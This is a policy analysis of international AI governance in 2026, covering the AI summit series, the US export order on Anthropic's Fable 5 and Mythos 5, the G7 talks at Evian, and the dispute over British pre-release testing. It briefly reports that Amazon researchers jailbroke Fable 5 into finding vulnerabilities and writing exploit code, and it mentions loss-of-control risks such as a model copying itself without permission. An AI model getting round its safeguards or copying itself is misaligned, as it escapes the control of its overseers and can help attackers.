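The American delegation was no more supportive of international rules in New Delhi than it had been in Paris. Its leader, the White House science adviser Kratsios (2026), said "We totally reject global governance of AI" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that focusing on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He welcomed the series' progress from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but wondered whether the changes were much more than cosmetic. On 20 February, Common Dreams still did not expect the United States to sign.

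Kratsios did not explain the decision in his speech, so the reasons can only be inferred from the text and the circumstances. The text had changed in ways that suited Washington. It included a promise to respect "national sovereignty" and treated energy as a matter of efficiency. MeriTalk pointed out that the passage on security fits the Trump administration's policy, because Kratsios also prefers rules for particular sectors and uses. Brookings suggests that the administration may accept voluntary cooperation even though it opposes binding rules and new international bodies.

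The United States also had more to gain from pleasing the host. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summed up its message as "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". Kratsios used "sovereignty" to mean that countries should buy American chips and models and run them under their own control. He announced new finance for developing countries that import American AI, and Peace Corps volunteers to help them use it. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. Refusing to sign India's declaration that week would have been awkward, and signing it had no downside.

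### Three texts on the same danger

The change in the series is clearest in what governments wrote about severe risks from frontier models.

| Text | On severe risks | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Shared scientific study and national policies based on risk |
| Paris, 2025 | No description of such risks; AI is "a major paradigm shift" | Praise for the earlier summits, but no new plan |
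| New Delhi, 2026 | "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" | Voluntary industry measures and a shared collection of tools |

All 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, except Nigeria and Türkiye, also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. None of these 26 formally withdrew the Bletchley warning, but they didn't reaffirm it either, and the New Delhi declaration doesn't refer to the previous summits. The February 2026 report by Bengio and his team showed that the evidence had not become more reassuring in the meantime.

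### Did too many countries dilute the text?

One explanation is that the Paris and New Delhi texts had many more signatories than the Bletchley Declaration, and wording that 90 countries can accept is bound to be weaker than wording that 28 can accept. Some of the record supports this. CSIS thought that the size of the Paris summit made agreement harder, and India waited a day to collect more signatures. At Bletchley Park, ten countries and the EU agreed to more on testing than the full group did.

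But China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States had all signed a warning of "catastrophic" harm in 2023, so Fiji and Bolivia would seem to have little reason to refuse the same warning.

The number of participants was probably not the main cause, because smaller groups mostly dropped their language on severe risks too. The network of testing institutes still had ten members when it removed "safety" from its name in December 2025. The G7's membership did not change either, yet under Canada's presidency that year it turned to AI adoption and economic growth. The company commitments made in New Delhi also leave out severe risks, although they did not need the approval of 90 governments.

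The change of hosts and of American administration explains this better. France and India chose their themes long before anyone counted signatures, and both had an industry to promote. After January 2025, Washington would also sign only a text that avoided the approach Vance had rejected. The same seven G7 members again named cyberattacks and biological weapons as dangers when they met in Paris in May 2026, so governments can return to the subject without a change of participants.

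The wider membership probably affected the agenda, because most of the newcomers import AI and need cheap computing power more than thresholds for models they do not build. According to Brookings, the shift toward spreading AI reflects a widespread fear that regulation, cost or unsuitable systems will leave countries behind.

### The plans for Geneva

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI "as a driver of prosperity and progress for all", and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The word "safe" returns, but it describes how people use AI and not how companies develop it. This wording leaves out dangers that arise before anyone uses a model, such as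 a model copying itself without permission during training. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says it has kept the framework open enough to respond to new developments, so the organisers could still add such risks.

Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the CERN physics laboratory, is coordinating the preparations as the government's delegate. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The government accepts sponsors but has ruled out letting them influence the agenda or the political outcome. That rule is sensible after complaints that the New Delhi summit felt like a trade fair.

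Switzerland has started consulting earlier and more openly than Britain did in 2023. It plans a "Road to Geneva", a series of preliminary events open to governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its communications office joined an online workshop on 6 May 2026 with participants from five regions, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). To inform planning for the summit, ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) collects recurring themes and proposals from a roundtable and 55 written submissions, 52 of them substantive. It is not a representative survey.

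Some of the requests are already public. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition in July 2026, asked for AI governance firmly based on human rights and a process that includes more than governments. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. All three are possible with existing models. For the summit itself, Switzerland wants to emphasize participation by developing countries and connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses. According to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026), Swiss officials also want to align innovation with a rules-based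 international order, which may be hard to reconcile with Kratsios's position.

### Has the series lost its purpose?

After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits, so that governments could concentrate on existing bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. Brookings called the New Delhi summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", although its researchers found the discussions there useful. Britain had founded the series because other forums neglected the most dangerous models. If the summits neglect them too, governments may not need another meeting about growth.

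Others welcomed the change in agenda. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, called the Paris declaration a "welcome shift", though they thought the summit had failed on governance. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* treats the changes as normal because each summit reflected its host's character.

Development and access do belong in the series. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. A government that depends on foreign suppliers has good reason to care about price, language and whether those suppliers can cut it off. Countries that get nothing from a process are also unlikely to support its rules on safety. But the New Delhi summit did little for access either. Its declaration contains no figure for computing power or funding, and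 the large sums announced that week came mostly from companies investing in India.

The stronger complaint is therefore about what the hosts removed. Many organisations already work on development, but the United States and China rarely endorse the same statement about dangerous AI, and they did so at Bletchley Park in 2023. Switzerland could keep everything India added and still ask both governments to repeat that warning, with a plan for sharing test results. If either refused, the other participants would at least know which government no longer supported it.

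## Allied access to American frontier models in 2026

In New Delhi in February 2026, American officials urged other countries to build on American AI. On 12 June, the US government cut those countries off from two of the most capable American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by requiring the company to get a licence before any foreigner could use them. It made no exception for allies. It withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after G7 leaders meeting at Evian, in France, had discussed an exemption for "trusted partners". In September, the government asked American developers to keep new models from British testers until US officials had reviewed them, but it reportedly dropped the request within weeks.

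### What the June order required

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was given only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The requirement covered "deemed exports", which means giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's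 *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that foreign nationals included everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. Anthropic therefore needed permission to serve a bank in Frankfurt or to let its own foreign employees use the models, just as it did to serve a customer in Moscow.

Published accounts disagree about whether the government shut the models down. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that the government ordered Anthropic "to suspend two of its frontier models". But according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive "did not order a general public shutdown". Lutnick's letter supports the second account, because it required a licence for foreign users but let Americans keep using the models.

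Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it received the government's letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right in the letter to change the list "at any time". On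 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, writing in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that a licence was "no longer required".

| Date, 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
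| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with other partners still waiting |

Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security problems, DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic also publicly committed to give the US government early access to important new models and their safeguards, warn it quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a common industry standard. The company hoped this could offer "the beginnings of a template" for global coordination, but it made no matching promises to allied governments.

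### The security case for the order

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. According to Axios, the administration said that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

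Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners denied China very little. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases.

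But Washington had grounds for concern beyond what Amazon found. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 would offer the same help without its safeguards, and Anthropic had acknowledged that someone would probably find a general way past them eventually. An official who learned of one successful bypass within three days of the launch had reason to worry that more would follow. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce's concern about foreign military intelligence services had a factual basis.

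The order's reach is much harder to justify. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, and then applied it to every foreign person. Mayer Brown called this "without precedent". Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments therefore had no formal opportunity to ask how it would affect allies.

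Commerce's legal authority was also uncertain. Its own export office had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and a bill to extend Commerce's powers to remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". That would also help allies, because a foreign government can't easily object to a decision made without a published procedure or stated reasons.

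### The G7 summit at Evian

The G7 summit opened on 15 June with both models still switched off. During the opening dinner, several delegates discussed an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", mainly with Lutnick, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). One of the article's diplomatic sources said the partners could be countries or companies. If France qualified, its government might be able to extend access to the country's banks, power companies and testing institute, whereas if only companies qualified, Washington would choose them one by one.

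On 17 June the leaders held a working lunch with the heads of AI companies on the theme of "safe, rapid and effective deployment". Bitter describes it as the first time several AI chief executives had attended a working session with G7 leaders. The guest list included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). It also included the heads of smaller companies from the other G7 countries, such as Mistral, Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI.

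The largest companies called for global rules. Li (2026) pointed out in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules. The Europeans mostly asked for access to American models. The National reported that Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, hoped for "intensive co-ordination with the American government" because the technology should be available to all countries, and that he said Europe needed to catch up. The newspaper's diplomatic sources called the talks on sharing models "delicate and evolving".

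The G7 leaders agreed to very little on frontier AI in writing. In their statement on the economy, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss frontier AI's opportunities and risks with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement.

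The statement does not mention access to models or the order of 12 June. The leaders called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy and other commodities. Bitter also credits them with agreeing to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, although that wording is not in the economic statement.

The trusted partners scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters report on techpartner.news. Bitter reports that President Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks.

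### What became of the trusted partners scheme

American officials and companies have used the phrase "trusted partners" for several different arrangements, which makes it easy to overestimate what allies gained.

| Arrangement | Who would get access | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption of 26 June | American organisations that Commerce had approved, for Mythos 5 | Commerce withdrew the underlying controls four days later |
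| Scheme discussed at Evian | Allied countries or companies | The governments do not appear to have announced it |
| White House early-access list | Companies, before a model's public release | In use, with unclear rules |

The White House list grew out of a separate change in American policy. Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide for themselves who could use their most powerful models first. In July, CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organisations got access. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to the repost *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift of power from technology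 companies to the government.

OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 in stages in June at the government's request, starting with a small group of partners. Axios reported that the company said such government reviews were not sustainable. Companies wanted to be on the White House list, but people outside the administration found it confusing, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. A place on the list would help a company prepare for a new model, but it would not give its home government anything to test.

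From 1 July, people in allied countries could again use Fable 5 on the same general terms as Americans. Mythos 5 remained much harder to get, and the June order was never the only obstacle. Until the middle of June, Anthropic had largely chosen who could use Mythos, and Rose and colleagues reported that no European bank had received it by then.

In early July the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to an Axios report in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Anthropic had earlier planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. But when it released Mythos 5.1 that September, it again limited the model to American organisations and said that it was working with the US government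 to expand access. Allied organisations therefore had to wait again for the new version, and needed both Anthropic and Washington to agree.

### The dispute over British testing

The next disagreement was over who would test new models first. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

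A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted its own systems to be secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

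A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, so a government may reasonably want to repair its own systems before the model spreads. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, and Britain's testers are looking for the same dangers. Delaying the testers' access also makes their work less useful, because a developer can act on a warning more easily before a release than after it.

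The claim of a consistent policy is harder to assess. Anthropic said in June that both the US government and the British institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. American officials may have tested them first then too. If they did not, the September request ended an arrangement that had worked three months earlier.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give Britain early access. A Reuters article in The Straits Times called this a softer American stance on international safety work, but gave no reason for the change. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. British diplomacy may have persuaded the White House, but the administration was also becoming more willing to impose duties on developers at the time. Two days before the Telegraph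 report, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents.

### The digital ministers' meeting of 20 October

Nine days after the Telegraph's report, the French minister for AI and digital affairs hosted an online meeting of the G7 digital ministers. 春夏冬 gives a detailed account of the chair's statement on frontier AI, which names two groups of risks. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second is misuse, particularly for cyberattacks or developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Three years earlier, Britain had also focused the Bletchley Park summit on misuse and loss of control.

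According to the statement, G7 members need a coordinated and converging approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents. The ministers also discussed what developers could do at every stage of a model's life, including before release. They looked to existing bodies and tools for the practical work, such as the international network of testing institutes, standards organisations, an OECD working party and the Hiroshima reporting framework. Cooperation with developers would be voluntary.

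The most concrete idea was a dedicated high-level group, which the ministers considered as one of several options but did not decide to create. The G7 already deals with the subject through four channels: a digital working group, a group of cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and financial supervisors, and a cyber group under the foreign ministers. A high-level group could bring them together when a serious problem develops quickly. The June order would have been a good test of such a group, because it affected trade, banking, cybersecurity and diplomacy within a few days.

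Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the ministers' discussion on protecting young people online, but not the one on frontier AI. Kenya and South Korea belong to the network of testing institutes whose work the ministers wanted to use, so leaving them out of that discussion was a missed opportunity.

Macron returned to the subject on 9 November, when he chaired a call on AI that Prime Minister Burnham joined, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). The resulting text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), credits the Hiroshima process and the companies' Seoul commitments with preparing the ground for cooperation. In the first of its three commitments, policymakers, researchers and developers promise a common framework, supported by shared technical standards, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

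Canada and the Netherlands published the same text, Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) and the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked means of enforcement. A common framework would make it easier for Britain and the United States to use each other's results, but Britain would still need access to the model.

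### Consultation when one member holds the models

Allied leaders did not dispute that the models could be dangerous. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly at the Evian lunch. Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn, said he did not blame Trump for the order, because Anthropic had promoted its models as highly capable of finding software flaws.

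The best American argument for acting alone is speed. If officials believe that a model on general release can help an adversary break into military or financial systems, they can't wait for seven governments to agree. Telling more people about the weakness could also help attackers find it. The United States has the most information about these models and legal authority over the companies that make them, so it is best able to act in an emergency.

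That argument justifies a short suspension without warning, but not treating Canada and Japan like Russia or giving allies no explanation afterwards. In his letter, Lutnick did not even give Anthropic the details of his security concern.

Von der Leyen's main argument was that American and European financial systems "are interconnected". This was partly a request for a commercial advantage, since European companies want the best models as much as American ones do, but it is also a good security argument. If American banks can use Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws and German banks can't, attackers may concentrate on the German banks, and the damage could spread to their American partners. This supports access for carefully chosen defenders, which is roughly what the trusted partners scheme might have provided.

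Other allies worried more about depending on the United States. Zach Meyers of the think tank CERRE told the Associated Press that losing access to advanced models could leave Europe or Canada "in an extremely vulnerable position". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the order showed a need to "build out and diversify". Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, wanted partners to help design the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

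There is no public sign that Washington consulted its allies before 12 June. It listened to them at Evian and lifted the controls thirteen days after the summit, but the timing is weak evidence that they influenced the decision. The official explanation was that Commerce had reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong users after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and made promises to the US government. The reported reversal on British testing might be a better example of allied influence, though nobody has publicly explained it.

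Allies have some bargaining power. In late June the EU and several European governments joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance, so the United States evidently wants their help with chips and minerals. The Europeans could have asked for reliable access to models in return. Countries can also support other suppliers, as Canada plans to do with like-minded governments. An executive at Cohere, which would benefit from such a policy, told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". But an alternative months behind the best American models would be of limited use to a bank facing attackers who have a better model.

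A more modest agreement could deal with much of the problem. Washington could promise to tell G7 governments its reasons within a day of restricting a model, and to exempt their testing institutes unless it had a specific concern about one. It could still act first in an emergency. The high-level group proposed in October could receive the explanation, but only if the United States agreed to give one.

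## Membership and commitments compared

The Hiroshima process and the summit series share more members than their reputations suggest. Seventeen of the twenty governments that the United States consulted in July 2023 have joined both. The ten countries that agreed on testing at Bletchley Park were the G7 plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The biggest difference is China, which signed three of the summits' broad declarations but is not part of the Hiroshima process.

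### The two frameworks side by side

| | Hiroshima AI Process | Summit series |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The G7 and the EU; 66 countries and regions in the Friends Group in March 2026 | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley Park; 90 countries and the EU in New Delhi |
| Who wrote the text | A G7 working group under a Japanese chair, with input from the OECD | Each host, in talks with the other governments |
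| Who is addressed | Developers of advanced AI | Mainly governments, with separate pledges for companies |
| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying models, bias, privacy, disinformation, copyright | Severe risks from frontier models in 2023 and 2024; mostly access, growth and energy since |
| What is promised | Eleven actions, from testing to data protection | Cooperation and research by governments; safety frameworks by companies |
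| Follow-up | Voluntary company reports, which the OECD publishes without verifying them | A scientific report and joint tests; outside groups grade the company frameworks |
| Who keeps it running | The OECD, Japan's communications ministry and the G7 presidency | The next host; Britain coordinates the testing network |

The G7 governments made one practical promise of their own in the code, to "develop proposals" for monitoring tools. They kept it with the reporting framework, which opened fifteen months later. Governments at the Seoul summit took on the harder task of proposing shared thresholds for severe risk, but had no results to present in Paris.

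Staffing helps explain the difference. The OECD can run a questionnaire no matter which country holds the G7 presidency, and Japan still organises the Friends Group three years after its presidency ended. The summit series has no secretariat, so each host can choose a new subject.

An office can keep a process going, but it can't make members take part. Only 34 of the Friends Group's 66 members attended its March 2026 meeting in Tokyo, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), and nine countries, including Japan, sent someone of ministerial rank. The World Bank, which co-hosted the meeting with the OECD, announced an AI academy for officials in developing countries, which may help poor countries' ministries more than membership does.

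### How far the memberships overlap

The official lists show what became of the twenty governments consulted in July 2023.

| Step | How many of the twenty | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit | 18 | Mexico, New Zealand |
| Had signed it by October 2024 | 19 | Mexico |
| Had joined the Friends Group by October 2025 | 18 | Brazil, the Philippines |
| Had done both | 17 | Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines |

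The overlap is high, but it doesn't show that these governments joined because of the American consultation. Most of them were rich allies or large regional powers that Britain and Japan would have invited anyway. Brazil attended the 2026 Tokyo meeting as an observer, so it may still join.

Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley Park, 21 were on the Friends Group list that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published in October 2025. The other seven were Brazil, China, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Ukraine. Switzerland, the next summit host, had joined by March 2026.

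The Friends Group has 57 member countries, about twice as many as the Bletchley group, but 21 of the additional members belong to the EU, which had signed at Bletchley Park as a bloc. Only fifteen Friends Group countries had no representation there, including Argentina, Egypt, Malaysia, Norway and Vietnam.

### Where China takes part

Every country with a leading developer endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and all of them except China belong to the Friends Group. The Bletchley testing agreement includes neither China nor the United Arab Emirates, which is home to two of the companies that later signed the Seoul commitments.

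China has signed the Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi declarations, which describe AI or set out broad aims. It also has an adviser on the panel of the International AI Safety Report. It is absent from every arrangement in which governments planned to exchange test results or compare methods, including the testing agreement and the network of institutes. It signed neither government text in Seoul, although three Chinese companies signed the commitments for developers.

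Chinese companies are probably ineligible to report under the Hiroshima code, because China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI. The G7 wrote the code for developers everywhere, but the OECD's rules keep the second most important group of developers from reporting on it. Changing the eligibility rule would have little downside. The OECD doesn't endorse the reports it publishes, so accepting one from Zhipu AI or Alibaba would not mean approving of the company or its government.

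### One promise in four texts

Outside testing appears in all four of the main texts from 2023 and 2024. The table follows the wording.

| Text | Who is responsible | When | Key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, July 2023 | Companies | For "all major public releases" of models in scope | "internal and external red-teaming" |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Developers | At several points, "in particular before deployment" | "independent external testing measures" |
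| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | Developers test; governments see that outsiders also do | "before and after those models are deployed" | "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies | Risk assessment before release, with no date for outside tests | "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate" |

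The deadline for testing became firmer between July and October 2023. The White House's introduction to the pledges said companies had a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", but the numbered commitment on testing sets no such deadline. The fact sheet does promise that companies will test products "before their release", wording that HSToday, a homeland security news site, reprinted. The G7 put the deadline into the operative text of its code. It also made the testing itself "independent", whereas the American companies had promised only to draw on independent experts in a testing programme they designed.

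The wording also became weaker. In the American text, companies "commit" to red-teaming, while under the Hiroshima code testing "should" take place. This was hard to avoid, since the G7 governments could not promise anything on behalf of companies that had not yet endorsed anything.

At Bletchley Park, governments accepted some responsibility for the first time. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak presented the agreement as the work of "like-minded governments" building on the Hiroshima process. The group included all the G7 members, which supports his description. A Reuters report carried by Rappler described the result more modestly, as agreement on "the principle" that models should be rigorously assessed.

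The wording on outside testing then became weaker in Seoul. The companies reaffirmed external red-teaming as current best practice, but in the new paragraphs on managing risk they promised only to consider outside results "as appropriate" and to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". A company could meet both requirements by explaining that nobody outside had tested its model. The commitment on how to respond to bad results became firmer, because the companies promised not to release a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds.

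The Seoul text, in the copy archived by AGORA, also gives examples of outside evaluators: independent third parties, a company's "home government" (that of the country where it has its headquarters) and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". For OpenAI and Anthropic, the home government is that of the United States, so the British institute fits these examples only if the US government deems it appropriate or it counts as an independent third party. When the White House asked both companies in September 2026 to keep new models from British testers, it used an influence that the Seoul text had already partly acknowledged.

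The ten governments and the EU did little in Seoul to strengthen their own commitments. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they affirmed the importance of working together but only "acknowledg[ed]" the Bletchley testing statement, which is weaker than reaffirming it.

Companies' conduct did not closely follow the wording of the summit texts. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had yet to give the British institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley Park. (The joint statement contains no such promise by four companies, so either they made it separately or the press had adopted Britain's firmer account of the agreement.) Yet a year later, after the looser Seoul text, OpenAI named both the British and American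 institutes among its outside testers. Agreements between individual companies and institutes seem to have mattered more than the governments' joint texts.

### The case for a small group of allies

The argument for a small group is that its members share values, can therefore agree faster, and can promise one another more.

The Hiroshima process has appealed to shared values from the start. In their October 2023 statement, the G7 leaders said they wanted to protect "our shared principles including the rule of law and democratic values" (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2023). The G7 members do share these principles, but this is much less true of the Friends Group, which includes Laos and Vietnam, both one-party states.

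It also failed an important test in June 2026, when the US government put its closest allies under the same licence requirement as everyone else. Kirton (2026), of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, was more hopeful in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, arguing that the United States needs help from "trusted G7 friends" to keep its own systems secure and to stay ahead of China, so its interests will bring it back to cooperation. The withdrawal of the order two weeks later fits that prediction, but the September request about British testers does not. Kirton's argument also relies on a shared rival rather than shared values, and that rivalry may hold the group together only while its members see China in the same way.

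A large group with a fixed date and a short text can agree as quickly as a small one, which weakens the claim that small groups move faster. The G7 took just over five months to get from the Hiroshima summit to its code of conduct. Britain took slightly less than five months from announcing its summit to getting 28 countries, including China, to sign the Bletchley Declaration. The comparison is unfair to the G7, though, because its code is much more detailed.

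The best-supported claim is that a small group can promise more. The smaller group at Bletchley Park accepted a role for governments in testing, which the full group did not, and the G7 wrote eleven actions where the summit governments wrote a paragraph. One counterexample is the promise not to release a dangerous model. It is the strongest in any of these texts, and companies from China and the United Arab Emirates signed it alongside American ones. Neither China's Zhipu AI nor France's Mistral AI has published the framework it promised.

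Kirton reports that G7 members complied with 74% of their summit commitments on AI and quantum computing, and with 91% of the digital commitments made at Kananaskis in 2025. The United States scored 84% on the Kananaskis commitments. These scores are encouraging, but the Kananaskis leaders mostly promised to spread AI, which their governments already wanted to do. High compliance with such promises is poor evidence that members would keep one that hurt a domestic company. Kirton gives no comparable figure for the summit series, so the scores can't show that small groups comply better than large ones.

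The companies disagree about membership too. According to *Évian 2026* (2026), a paper from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly argued at the G7 summit for coordination among democratic allies and tighter export controls on China. Altman of OpenAI proposed an approach based on technical standards and testing, which many took to be more open and global. Export controls on China would also hold back competitors of all three companies, so a company head's argument for them deserves some skepticism.

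France tried a compromise at Evian, keeping the G7's membership unchanged but bringing Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea into the preparatory talks. The Policy Center calls this "flexible geometry" and thinks it makes the group more responsive but also raises questions about legitimacy. Guests can influence a discussion but have no right to an invitation the following year, and the five countries were not included when the digital ministers discussed frontier AI that October.

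### The case for wide membership

Supporters of a wider group also argue that China's developers are too important to leave out, that rules need the consent of the people they affect, and that developers can avoid the rules in any country they don't cover.

Open Chinese models are only months behind the leading closed models at hacking, so a testing system that covers only American and European companies gives the world a few months' warning at best. That warning is useful, but it is no substitute for cooperation with Chinese developers.

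Inviting China has so far produced little beyond shared wording, and none of the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul has published a safety framework. This record shows that broad declarations don't change what Chinese developers do, but nobody seems to have tested whether China would accept something more specific. Britain apparently chose to keep China out of the testing agreement, and no government has publicly offered Beijing even a narrow exchange, for example on how to test whether a model can copy itself.

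The most-cited evidence on consent comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group the UN formed in October 2023. The report found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, a declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial text.

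| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern European | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
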